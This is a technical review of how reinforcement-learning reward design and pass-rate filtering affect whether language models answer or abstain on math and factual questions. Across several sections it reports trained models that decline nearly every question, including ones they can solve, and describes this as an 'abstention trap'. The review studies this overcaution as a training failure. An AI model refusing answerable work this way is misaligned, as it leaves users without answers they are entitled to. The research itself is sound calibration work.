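The penalty for abstaining grows with the number of correct rollouts. If seven are correct and the eighth is an "I don't know", the abstention gets −2.65, which is reasonable because the model declined a problem it nearly always solves. But when one rollout in eight succeeds by luck, an abstention still gets −0.38, even if the model fails the problem 95% of the time and declining would have been better.

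Such penalties are fairly common on hard problems. If each of the other seven rollouts has a 5% chance of being correct, there is a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one succeeds and GRPO penalizes the abstention. Otherwise, GRPO leaves the abstention alone. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance of a penalty is 54%.

### What the filter changes in a batch

The formulas imply that *DAPO*'s filter fills each batch with groups in which declining can only be penalized, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. If 41% of groups are mixed, as the MiMo team measured, training would penalize an "I don't know" in about 210 groups of an unfiltered batch of 512, and in all 512 groups of a filtered one.

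Discarding the roughly 300 unanimous groups in the unfiltered batch doesn't remove anything that would have offset the penalties for declining, because those groups don't reinforce declining. The trainer also has to generate more groups to find 512 mixed ones, so the pressure against declining is about the same per rollout generated. Refusals may still disappear in fewer updates with the filter.

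An offline filter is different because the model never returns to the discarded problems. Suppose that, later in training, the model would have solved one of them once in 16 attempts. Any abstention in that group would then have received an advantage of −√(1/15) ≈ −0.26. Discarding the problem avoids this penalty for declining on the kind of problem where declining makes sense.

But the saved rollouts go to easier problems, where the penalties are larger. Which effect matters more depends on how much a habit learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, and that can't be worked out from the formulas alone.

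### When all-wrong groups do affect the update

The argument so far relies on every rollout in an all-wrong group having an advantage of zero. That holds for plain GRPO with a strictly binary reward, but not with several common additions.

Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting too far from those of the starting model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that can still produce an update. If the trainer keeps an all-wrong group, the penalty pulls the model back toward its original responses to that problem. A starting model that often declined would keep some of that tendency, and dropping the group would remove the pull. But the penalty can't teach a model to decline more than it did at the start. *DAPO* leaves out the KL penalty, so its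 filter has no such pull to remove.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. In simplified form, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.2 and all the rollouts fail, each has an advantage of −0.2, and the update makes them all less likely.

This doesn't favor declining either. Suppose the model can never solve the problem and declines in one rollout out of ten. Suppressing a failed attempt makes declining slightly more likely, because some of the probability taken from that attempt shifts to declining. Suppressing an "I don't know" makes declining less likely, and the effect is nine times as large. Failed attempts are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel on average, leaving only noise. The noise also fades as the critic learns to predict 0 for this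 problem. If the model sometimes succeeds, the net effect favors attempting.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the critic with a running estimate of the model's success rate on each problem. A failure on a problem with an estimate of 10% gets −0.1 before rescaling, without any need for a group to compare it with. They keep never-solved problems but rarely sample them. A problem with an estimated success rate v has a sampling weight of

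$$\sqrt{v(1-v)} + 0.05$$

which is 0.55 at a success rate of 50% and 0.05 at zero, a ratio of eleven to one. The same cancellation applies to a problem the model can never solve.

A third possibility is to compare each rollout with the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If 40% of the rollouts in a batch are correct, every failure gets −0.82, including those in all-wrong groups. The filter therefore also changes the penalties in the groups that remain. If all-wrong groups make up 30% of that batch, removing them raises the success rate to 57%, and every remaining failure gets −1.15, whether it is a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The paper also offers a variant that subtracts the group's own mean first, which brings the advantages in an all-wrong group back to about zero.

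Length penalties are the one addition that could actively favor giving up, because they can give two wrong rollouts different rewards. Guan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B attempted puzzles beyond its ability, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as when it properly refused. In an all-wrong group, a short "I don't know" could therefore score higher than a long failed attempt, and GRPO would reinforce it. *DAPO*'s filter drops such groups, but Kimi k1.5 keeps them, so it might encourage short refusals. It would encourage quick guesses just as much.

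### Refusals disappear without a filter

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary training affects refusals. They used PPO with a binary reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40,007 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 rollouts, or about five passes through the data. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

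The tests used three sets of unanswerable questions:

- UMWP, from which they took 600 mathematics word problems that people had labeled unanswerable
- SelfAware, with 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located
- 246 checked problems from SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), a dataset they built themselves

Refusal rates fell for all four models after training, a loss that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the refusal rate after training was 2% or less.

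They don't describe any filtering by pass rate. They held out 300 of DeepScaleR's 40,307 problems at random and trained on the rest. They sampled only one rollout per problem at a time, so the trainer had no groups of all-wrong rollouts to drop. DeepScaleR's creators may have filtered the set themselves, but they can't have removed every problem that models of this size fail, since the Polaris team still found many never-solved problems in it.

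The models therefore stopped declining even though they were presumably still training on many problems they couldn't solve. The runs also included a critic and a weak KL penalty, two of the additions that let failures affect the update, but these weren't enough to preserve the refusals.

### Bringing refusals back with unanswerable problems

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues replaced part of the training set with unanswerable problems. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, alter DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question itself. o3-mini could also skip problems that were unsuitable for alteration.

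In one of the altered problems, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the integers begin with 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that condition, 37 also fits, because the integers could run from 27 to 44. A model given the standard training used 18 as the number of integers, which the problem doesn't give, and answered 37. A model trained with SUM identified both the starting point and the number of integers as unknown, and answered "I don't know".

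The reward was still binary, but "I don't know" now earned 1 on an unanswerable problem, and any other answer earned 0. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" still earned 0. The table compares standard training with training on data that was 10% SUM problems. The first three columns of results show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last shows accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

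| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models learned to decline most unanswerable questions, even on SelfAware, which has nothing to do with mathematics. The smallest model needed more examples, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when SUM problems made up 30% of the data. A 1% share had little effect on any of the models.

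Accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks. Losses were larger on AMC23, but each problem there counts for 2.5 points, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 7-point drop amounts to about three problems. When half the data was unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The results don't separate new mistakes from refusals of solvable problems, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from those refusals.

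Some overcaution would be unsurprising, because some of the altered problems were still answerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had made the problem unanswerable. On the rest, training may have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

Other work has found the same trade-off, sometimes in a more severe form. *Omni-Persona* (2026) tests a 3-billion-parameter model on personalized questions that involve text, images and sound. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model correctly abstained on 0.6% of them. Training on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions raised that to 63.0%, but recall on answerable questions fell 9.7 points below that of the untrained model. For agents that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that changing the share of unanswerable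 questions didn't produce a reliable boundary between answering and abstaining. One model refused 52.2% of the time, while models that had first been fine-tuned on examples kept answering unanswerable questions.

No one can answer SUM's problems, whereas many of the never-solved problems that a pass-rate filter removes are sound and merely too hard for the current model. In the SUM runs, declining a sound problem still earned 0, even if it was too hard for the model. The recovery shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to recognize a flawed question when the reward gives credit for declining it, but not that keeping never-solved problems would teach a model to recognize the limits of its own ability.

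### Refusing problems that are only too hard

Guan and colleagues tested this second kind of refusal with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine four, six or eight numbers to reach a target. The puzzles come with stored solutions, so even the difficult ones can be solved. The researchers trained two models using GRPO with a binary reward and groups of 16 responses. They do not describe a filter.

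| Countdown results | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 56.4% | 2.2% | 41.4% |

The smaller model became slightly more accurate but almost stopped refusing, so its share of wrong answers rose by about nine percentage points. The larger model became less accurate and refused less often. These results are close to what the payoff analysis predicts for a model trained on hard problems without being rewarded for declining them.

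The effect didn't carry over consistently to Sudoku, which wasn't part of the training. Refusals rose from 10.6% to 13.1% for the smaller model and fell from 18.6% to 13.1% for the larger one. A binary reward may therefore remove refusals mainly on tasks that resemble the training problems, although Shi and colleagues found broader losses.

### No experiment isolates the filter

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of removing never-solved problems on abstention or calibration. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled test in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using plain Reinforce, which subtracts no baseline, with four rollouts per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. Every rollout in an all-wrong group therefore gets −1, including any that answers "I don't know".

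Dropping the all-wrong groups raised the training reward substantially, while dropping only the all-correct ones helped little. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the all-wrong groups produce noisy and misleading updates. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the effects on declining cancel on average but add noise. It is harder to explain why subtracting each group's mean, which also reduces the advantages in all-wrong groups to zero, didn't raise the reward on its own. Xiong and colleagues tracked how far the model drifted from its starting point and how varied its output was, but not whether it declined or how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

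*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals, but the problems it removed from training were unsolvable for anyone. It added contradictions to some puzzles and competition mathematics problems and asked models to label those as unsolvable. When the training set contained only solvable problems, the share of unsolvable test problems that Llama3-8B detected fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. For Qwen3-4B it rose from 38.8% to 62.6%, so training without unsolvable problems doesn't always make a model worse at detecting them. The training may still have rewarded a separate response for problems beyond the model's ability, which could have contributed to that rise.

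Another of their comparisons tests more directly whether the filter is to blame, because it changed the reward and kept the problems the same. In both runs, Qwen3-1.7B trained only on solvable problems. It detected 68.8% of the unsolvable test problems when there was no penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, but only 4.2% when the penalty was 0.5. With the penalty, calling a training problem unsolvable could only lower the model's reward, much as answering "I don't know" can in a mixed group under a binary reward.

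There is less evidence on calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on DeepScaleR raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The experiment doesn't compare training with and without a filter, so it can't show whether filtering reduces or increases overconfidence.

A direct test would train the same starting model four times, with and without the never-solved problems, under a binary reward and under one that scores declining higher than a wrong answer. It would then measure refusals separately on solvable, too-hard and unanswerable problems. With plain GRPO and a binary reward, dropping all-wrong groups should make little difference to refusals, according to the formulas. Under the other reward, dropping them would remove updates that favor declining.

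## What happens when never-solved problems are kept and declining is rewarded?

When "I don't know" gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, never-solved problems can teach a model to decline, and discarding them removes much of that training signal. Models trained this way give far fewer wrong answers, but they usually also give fewer correct ones than models trained with a binary reward, and in some runs they end up declining every question. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions, not from the longer mathematics problems that pass-rate filters usually sort.

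### The rule a ternary reward sets

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for attempting the problem and 0 for declining. Attempting therefore has a higher average reward than declining only when p is above one half. Under a binary reward, it does whenever p is above zero.

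Other reward values change the threshold. If an abstention earns a and the other two rewards stay the same, attempting the problem has the higher expected reward when p is above (1 + a)/2. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, which puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3. Its prompt for mathematics problems lists the three rewards, so the model can take them into account.

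### An all-wrong group that teaches

GRPO has to arrive at this rule by comparing rollouts. Suppose a model fails a hard problem with six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under a binary reward all eight rollouts get 0, and the group teaches nothing. Under the ternary reward, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 + 0.75}{0.433} = +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-1 + 0.75}{0.433} = -0.58$$

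These advantages are the same as those for two correct and six wrong answers under a binary reward, except that the abstentions take the place of the correct answers. So the update makes the model more likely to decline this problem.

A model can learn to decline from a group of eight rollouts only if it declines in at least one of them. If all eight answers are wrong, each earns −1 and there is again no update. A model that declines in 1% of its rollouts does so at least once in only about 8% of groups.

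Training can also favor declining in some groups that contain correct answers. With two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.375 and the abstention gets an advantage of +0.44, whereas a binary reward would give it −0.58. Wei and colleagues call every group that contains both an abstention and a correct answer "anti-abstention". By their formula, that is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the one-half rule applied to a single group.

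A never-solved problem doesn't need a fixed label, unlike the unanswerable problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. If the model starts to solve a previously unsolved problem more often than not, the same reward favors answering over declining.

### Filtering on correctness or on reward variance

A group with no correct answers produces no update under a binary reward, but it can produce one when abstentions earn a third reward value. *DAPO*'s filter counts correct answers, so it would drop the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions even though that group would now produce an update.

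A filter on reward variance drops a group only when all its rewards are equal. The table compares the two filters under the ternary reward.

| Group of eight | Correctness filter | Variance filter | Effect on declining if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | Drops it | Drops it | None |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Drops it | Keeps it | More likely |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | Keeps it | Keeps it | More likely |
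| 7 correct, 1 abstention | Keeps it | Keeps it | Less likely |
| 8 abstentions | Drops it | Drops it | None |

The variance filter also keeps groups whose rewards differ for other reasons, such as a length penalty, so a developer who switches to it has to check what else the reward contains.

Switching filters during training doesn't help if an offline filter has already deleted the problem. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained search agents with a reward for abstaining, but first removed every question that the model failed in all of its trial rollouts, on the grounds that such questions provide "zero relative advantage". That is right for a binary reward, but under the paper's own reward, a group containing both failures and abstentions would have produced an update.

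The pass rates that an offline filter uses to discard never-solved questions can instead be used to train a model to decline them. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked a question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. For one of their comparison methods, they fine-tuned the model to answer the marked questions with "I don't know". They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for abstaining on a marked question. Averaged over four benchmarks, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones rose from 4.5 to 11.7 when they added this to a binary reward, but fell from 25.6 to 23.2 when they added it to the ternary reward. They attribute the drop to the marks going out of date as the model learns, which is also the main weakness of an offline filter.

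### Fewer wrong answers on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. The results on CRAG's test questions were:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The ternary reward halved the share of wrong answers compared with the binary reward, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points. The difference was largest on a subset of difficult questions that almost none of the methods could answer, which for these models are the test-set equivalent of never-solved problems. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all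 of them wrong.

### The abstention trap

The same reward worked much less well for Gao and colleagues, who developed KARL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 factual questions from NaturalQuestions. For each question, the model generated a group of eight short answers without written reasoning. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon declined everything. Every group then consisted of eight abstentions with equal rewards, so training could no longer change the model. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

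To find the cause, the researchers sorted groups of rollouts by the kinds of response they contained. They set aside groups with only one kind of response and groups without an abstention, since neither directly affects how often the model declines. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention always scores above the mean, so early training pushes the model toward declining before it has learned to answer the questions within its reach.

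In these groups, a smaller reward for abstaining encourages it just as strongly, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If an abstention earned 0.05 and a wrong answer 0, each abstention in the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions would still get an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer −0.58.

That may help explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain*. An agent that received 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer ended up declining 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, it declined 1.7%. To maximize expected reward, the agent should have answered whenever its chance of success was above 5%. The developers had already removed the never-solved questions, so a model can learn to decline almost every question even without them.

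How often the agent declines also depends on the starting model. When the developers first fine-tuned the agent on successful searches, it declined only 23.9% of questions even with an abstention reward of 0.2, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

### Paying for abstention only when every attempt fails

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group:

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
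|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct rollout | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct rollout | – | +1 | −1 |

When any rollout succeeds, KARL's reward is binary, and GRPO penalizes an abstention like a wrong answer. In the group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage falls back from +0.44 to −0.58. KARL's reward favors declining only in groups without a correct answer. *DAPO*'s filter drops those groups, so adding it would turn KARL's reward into an ordinary binary reward.

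The reward also encourages answering at much lower chances of success than one half. If the other seven rollouts all attempt the problem, an abstention earns +1 with probability (1 − p)⁷, the chance that they all fail. Attempting and declining then pay equally when

$$(1-p)^7 = p$$

which gives a threshold of about 20%. For groups of four it is about 32%, and for groups of 16 about 13%. These figures ignore GRPO's rescaling, and they rise if some of the other rollouts abstain. They fit part of what Gao and colleagues measured: the model declined 56.8% of questions after training with groups of four and 40.6% with groups of eight, but 42.2% with groups of 16.

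KARL delays teaching the model to abstain by splitting training into two equal stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain binary reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining entirely. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, so that the model learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong.

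The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions were:

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Static ternary reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the static ternary reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues describe KARL as reducing errors without sacrificing accuracy. That is true compared with the untrained model, but compared with the binary reward, KARL cut wrong answers by 27 points and correct ones by 13.6.

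With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which method is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The static reward produced 11.9% correct answers and 5.1% wrong ones, while KARL produced 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the static reward scores 6.8 points and KARL 2.1. On the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, which penalizes heavy abstention, KARL scores 51.3 and the static reward 26.0.

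The timing of the abstention training mattered. Without the first stage, Llama abstained on 50.0% of questions and answered only 36.0% correctly, much as it did with the static reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, abstentions disappeared, and the second stage never brought them back because the model no longer produced any "I don't know" responses for the new reward to reinforce.

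### Training without the hard questions

Gao and colleagues also kept KARL's reward fixed and changed the training questions. They ran the starting model ten times on each question and used the results to build an easy set and a hard set.

| Average success rate on the training questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% (standard set) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| About 10% (hard set) | 43.0% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
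| About 90% (easy set) | 48.5% | 0.5% | 51.0% |

After training on the easy set, the model almost never declined, even though declining would have earned a higher reward on questions it couldn't answer. The choice of training problems therefore matters a great deal when the reward favors declining, but probably makes little difference under a binary reward.

However, the easy set excludes many more hard questions than a typical pass-rate filter does. A model that solves a question 90% of the time will almost never fail it eight times in a row. INTELLECT-2's filter keeps much harder problems. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 25%, about one in ten groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. The experiment shows that the model must fail some training questions to learn to decline, but not that these must be questions it has never solved.

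### Scaling the reward with difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the value of an abstention to the difficulty of the problem. They estimate the model's success rate from the rollouts that attempted an answer:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}$$

An abstention is then worth 1 − 2p̂, which is +1 when every attempt failed, 0 when half succeeded and −1 when all succeeded.

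They first put this value directly into the reward, which weakened the incentive to solve hard problems, where correct answers are rare. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.89 under the ternary reward. With p̂ at 25%, each abstention earns 0.5 instead of 0, which raises the group's mean and lowers the correct answer's advantage to +1.26. In a trial, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. The F1 score for abstention, which combines recall (the share of questions the model should decline that it did decline) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted), rose only from 72.45 to 72.60.

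The final method computes the usual ternary advantages, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions only. In the example, the correct answer's advantage stays at +1.89 and each abstention's rises from +0.38 to +0.88. In the all-wrong group with two abstentions, each abstention's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.73.

Pan and colleagues object to the ternary reward's fixed threshold of one half, but their own adjustment also changes sign at one half, so it strengthens the push on both sides without moving the threshold. It also pushes harder toward declining in all-wrong groups, which Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. No collapse occurred, but training lasted only 20 steps.

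The gains were small. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each figure comes from one training run. Multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave worse results than using all of it or none, which may reflect variation between runs. The test questions also differ from never-solved problems, since many have a false premise or lack the information needed for an answer. On one set of unanswerable mathematics word problems, TIAR lowered Llama's F1 score from 78.9 to 77.6 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 92.9 to 94.0.

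### How much should an abstention earn?

Developers can also choose a different fixed reward for declining. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, the model answered 57.7% of questions correctly, got 26.9% wrong and declined 15.4%. With 0, it answered 56.6% correctly, got 19.4% wrong and declined 24.0%. With +0.5, it answered 50.5% correctly, got 15.8% wrong and declined 33.7%. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 therefore reduced correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by only 3.6.

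Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found much sharper changes on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. Each cell for the models gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, abstained on and answered wrongly, in that order.

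| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays when p is above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 6.6 / 48.6 | 65.4 / 7.3 / 27.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The thresholds explain much of the pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for declining gives the model no reason to decline, and neither model did. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly without the extra option, so at a reward of 0 it would earn slightly more by declining everything than by answering everything.

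When the reward for declining was +0.3, Granite answered no questions. A model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would have kept answering the questions it was sure of. Granite behaved as if the threshold applied to its average accuracy and not to each question separately. Qwen, which was more accurate to begin with, became more selective, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 71% before training to 82% after.

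Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar switch in school-level mathematics. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% of the training problems it attempted. When the reward for declining was less than 70.1% of the reward for a correct answer, no run ended with the model declining 80% or more of the test problems. Every run did when the reward for declining was high enough.

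### Competition mathematics and the missing first abstention

Jha and colleagues ran into a different obstacle on MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, where Granite almost never declined to begin with.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 0.03% | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention reward −0.25 | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on random abstentions, then reward −0.5 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% |
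| Fine-tuning to decline failed questions, then reward −0.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

If a model declines in 0.03% of rollouts, only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts contains an abstention. Keeping the never-solved problems can hardly teach such a model to decline, because nearly all of their groups contain only wrong answers.

Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", and in the other they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Both versions declined often but solved far fewer problems. The second was wrong about as often as the model that never declined, and right only a third as often. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many of its fine-tuning answers, about 60%, were "I don't know". Varying the reward for declining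 let them control how often this version declined, from 5.4% at −0.95 to 96.1% at 0, but even at −0.95 it solved only 25.2% of the problems.

The test sets had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop from 66% to 21% is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a small model limited to 1,024 tokens per response.

### Wrong stored answers become more harmful

Under a binary reward, a problem whose stored answer is wrong mostly wastes rollouts. Under a ternary reward, a correct solution to such a problem earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, so training can teach the model to decline a problem it can solve.

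A poor checker can badly distort training. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model judge the answers. When they used a rule-based checker instead, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions, got 3.6% wrong and answered almost none correctly. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which made solvable questions look like never-solved ones.

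The effect should be weaker in mathematics, where rule-based checkers recognize most correct answers. But flaws are more common among never-solved problems, as the SWE-Gym audit found for coding tasks. So a developer who wants to use these problems to teach a model to decline has more reason to check the problems' reference answers first than a developer who trains with a binary reward.

### Longer mathematical reasoning

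Models that learn to decline factual questions also decline more often on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Wei and colleagues' model declined 2.7% of the time, up from 0.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. That test is too easy to show much about declining. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of harder reasoning tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the static ternary reward raised the share of questions Llama declined from 2.1% to 28.1% and lowered its correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, Llama declined 11.3% and answered 62.5% correctly.

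The best evidence on hard mathematics comes from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention c and a wrong answer 0, so answering earns more reward on average than abstaining when p, the probability of a correct answer, is above c. Training with a standard algorithm closely related to GRPO again produced a model that always abstained.

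Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with a different objective:

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{correct}) + c\,\log P(\text{not wrong})$$

The logarithm of a small probability changes steeply, so a rare correct answer has a large influence on training, and the model doesn't stop trying as easily. A single model was trained for five values of c, each with its own prompt instruction. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses.

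On AIME, wrong answers fell from 79.1% with a binary reward to 8.9% with the most cautious setting (c = 0.8), while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Nearly all the problems the model newly declined were therefore ones it would otherwise have got wrong. With 79.1% wrong, at most 20.9% could have been correct under the binary reward, and so at most 17.8% under the cautious setting. When the cautious model did answer, it was therefore right at most two thirds of the time, below the 80% target set by its reward.

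GracefulRL also learns from groups without a correct answer. When c = 0.8, each abstention in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions gets a weight of about +0.3, and each wrong answer gets about −0.1. *DAPO*'s filter would remove these updates too, and such groups are probably common on problems as hard for the model as AIME.

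## Can declining be taught while the filter stays in place?

A model can probably be taught to decline while the filter stays in place if it learns to solve problems and to judge its answers separately. A developer can run reinforcement learning on the filtered problems, estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and withhold the doubtful ones. This avoids rewarding abstention directly, which can lead a model to refuse everything. But the estimate must also work for problems far beyond the model's ability, and the available tests only partly show that it does.

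### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyzed a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal model answers whenever its chance of success is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 82% when λ is 4.5. They proved that a model trained in small steps can instead drift toward abstaining on every problem, including those it can solve. This may explain KARL's abstention trap.

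In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. Let a be the probability that it does, v the log-odds of answering (the logarithm of a/(1 − a)), v₀ their value before training, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The update to v is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)p − λ, is the average reward for answering. The last part is the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its original behavior. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no push in either direction, even on problems where answering would raise its average reward.

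The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of problems, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1. With β at 0.01, this gives a penalty of about 0.02 reward per problem, while answering everything may lose far more.

The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, meaning that the average p in the training pool is below λ/(1 + λ).
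- The model decides whether to answer different problems using a shared internal signal with a limited range. Pressure to decline hard problems then makes it decline easy ones too.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the setting they analyzed, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, if the decision for each problem could change independently, training with a weak KL penalty would come close to the ideal rule.

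The collapse can also look like progress on the training curve. If the model's average reward starts below zero, it rises toward zero as the model stops answering. A developer would have to track how often the model answers to notice the problem.

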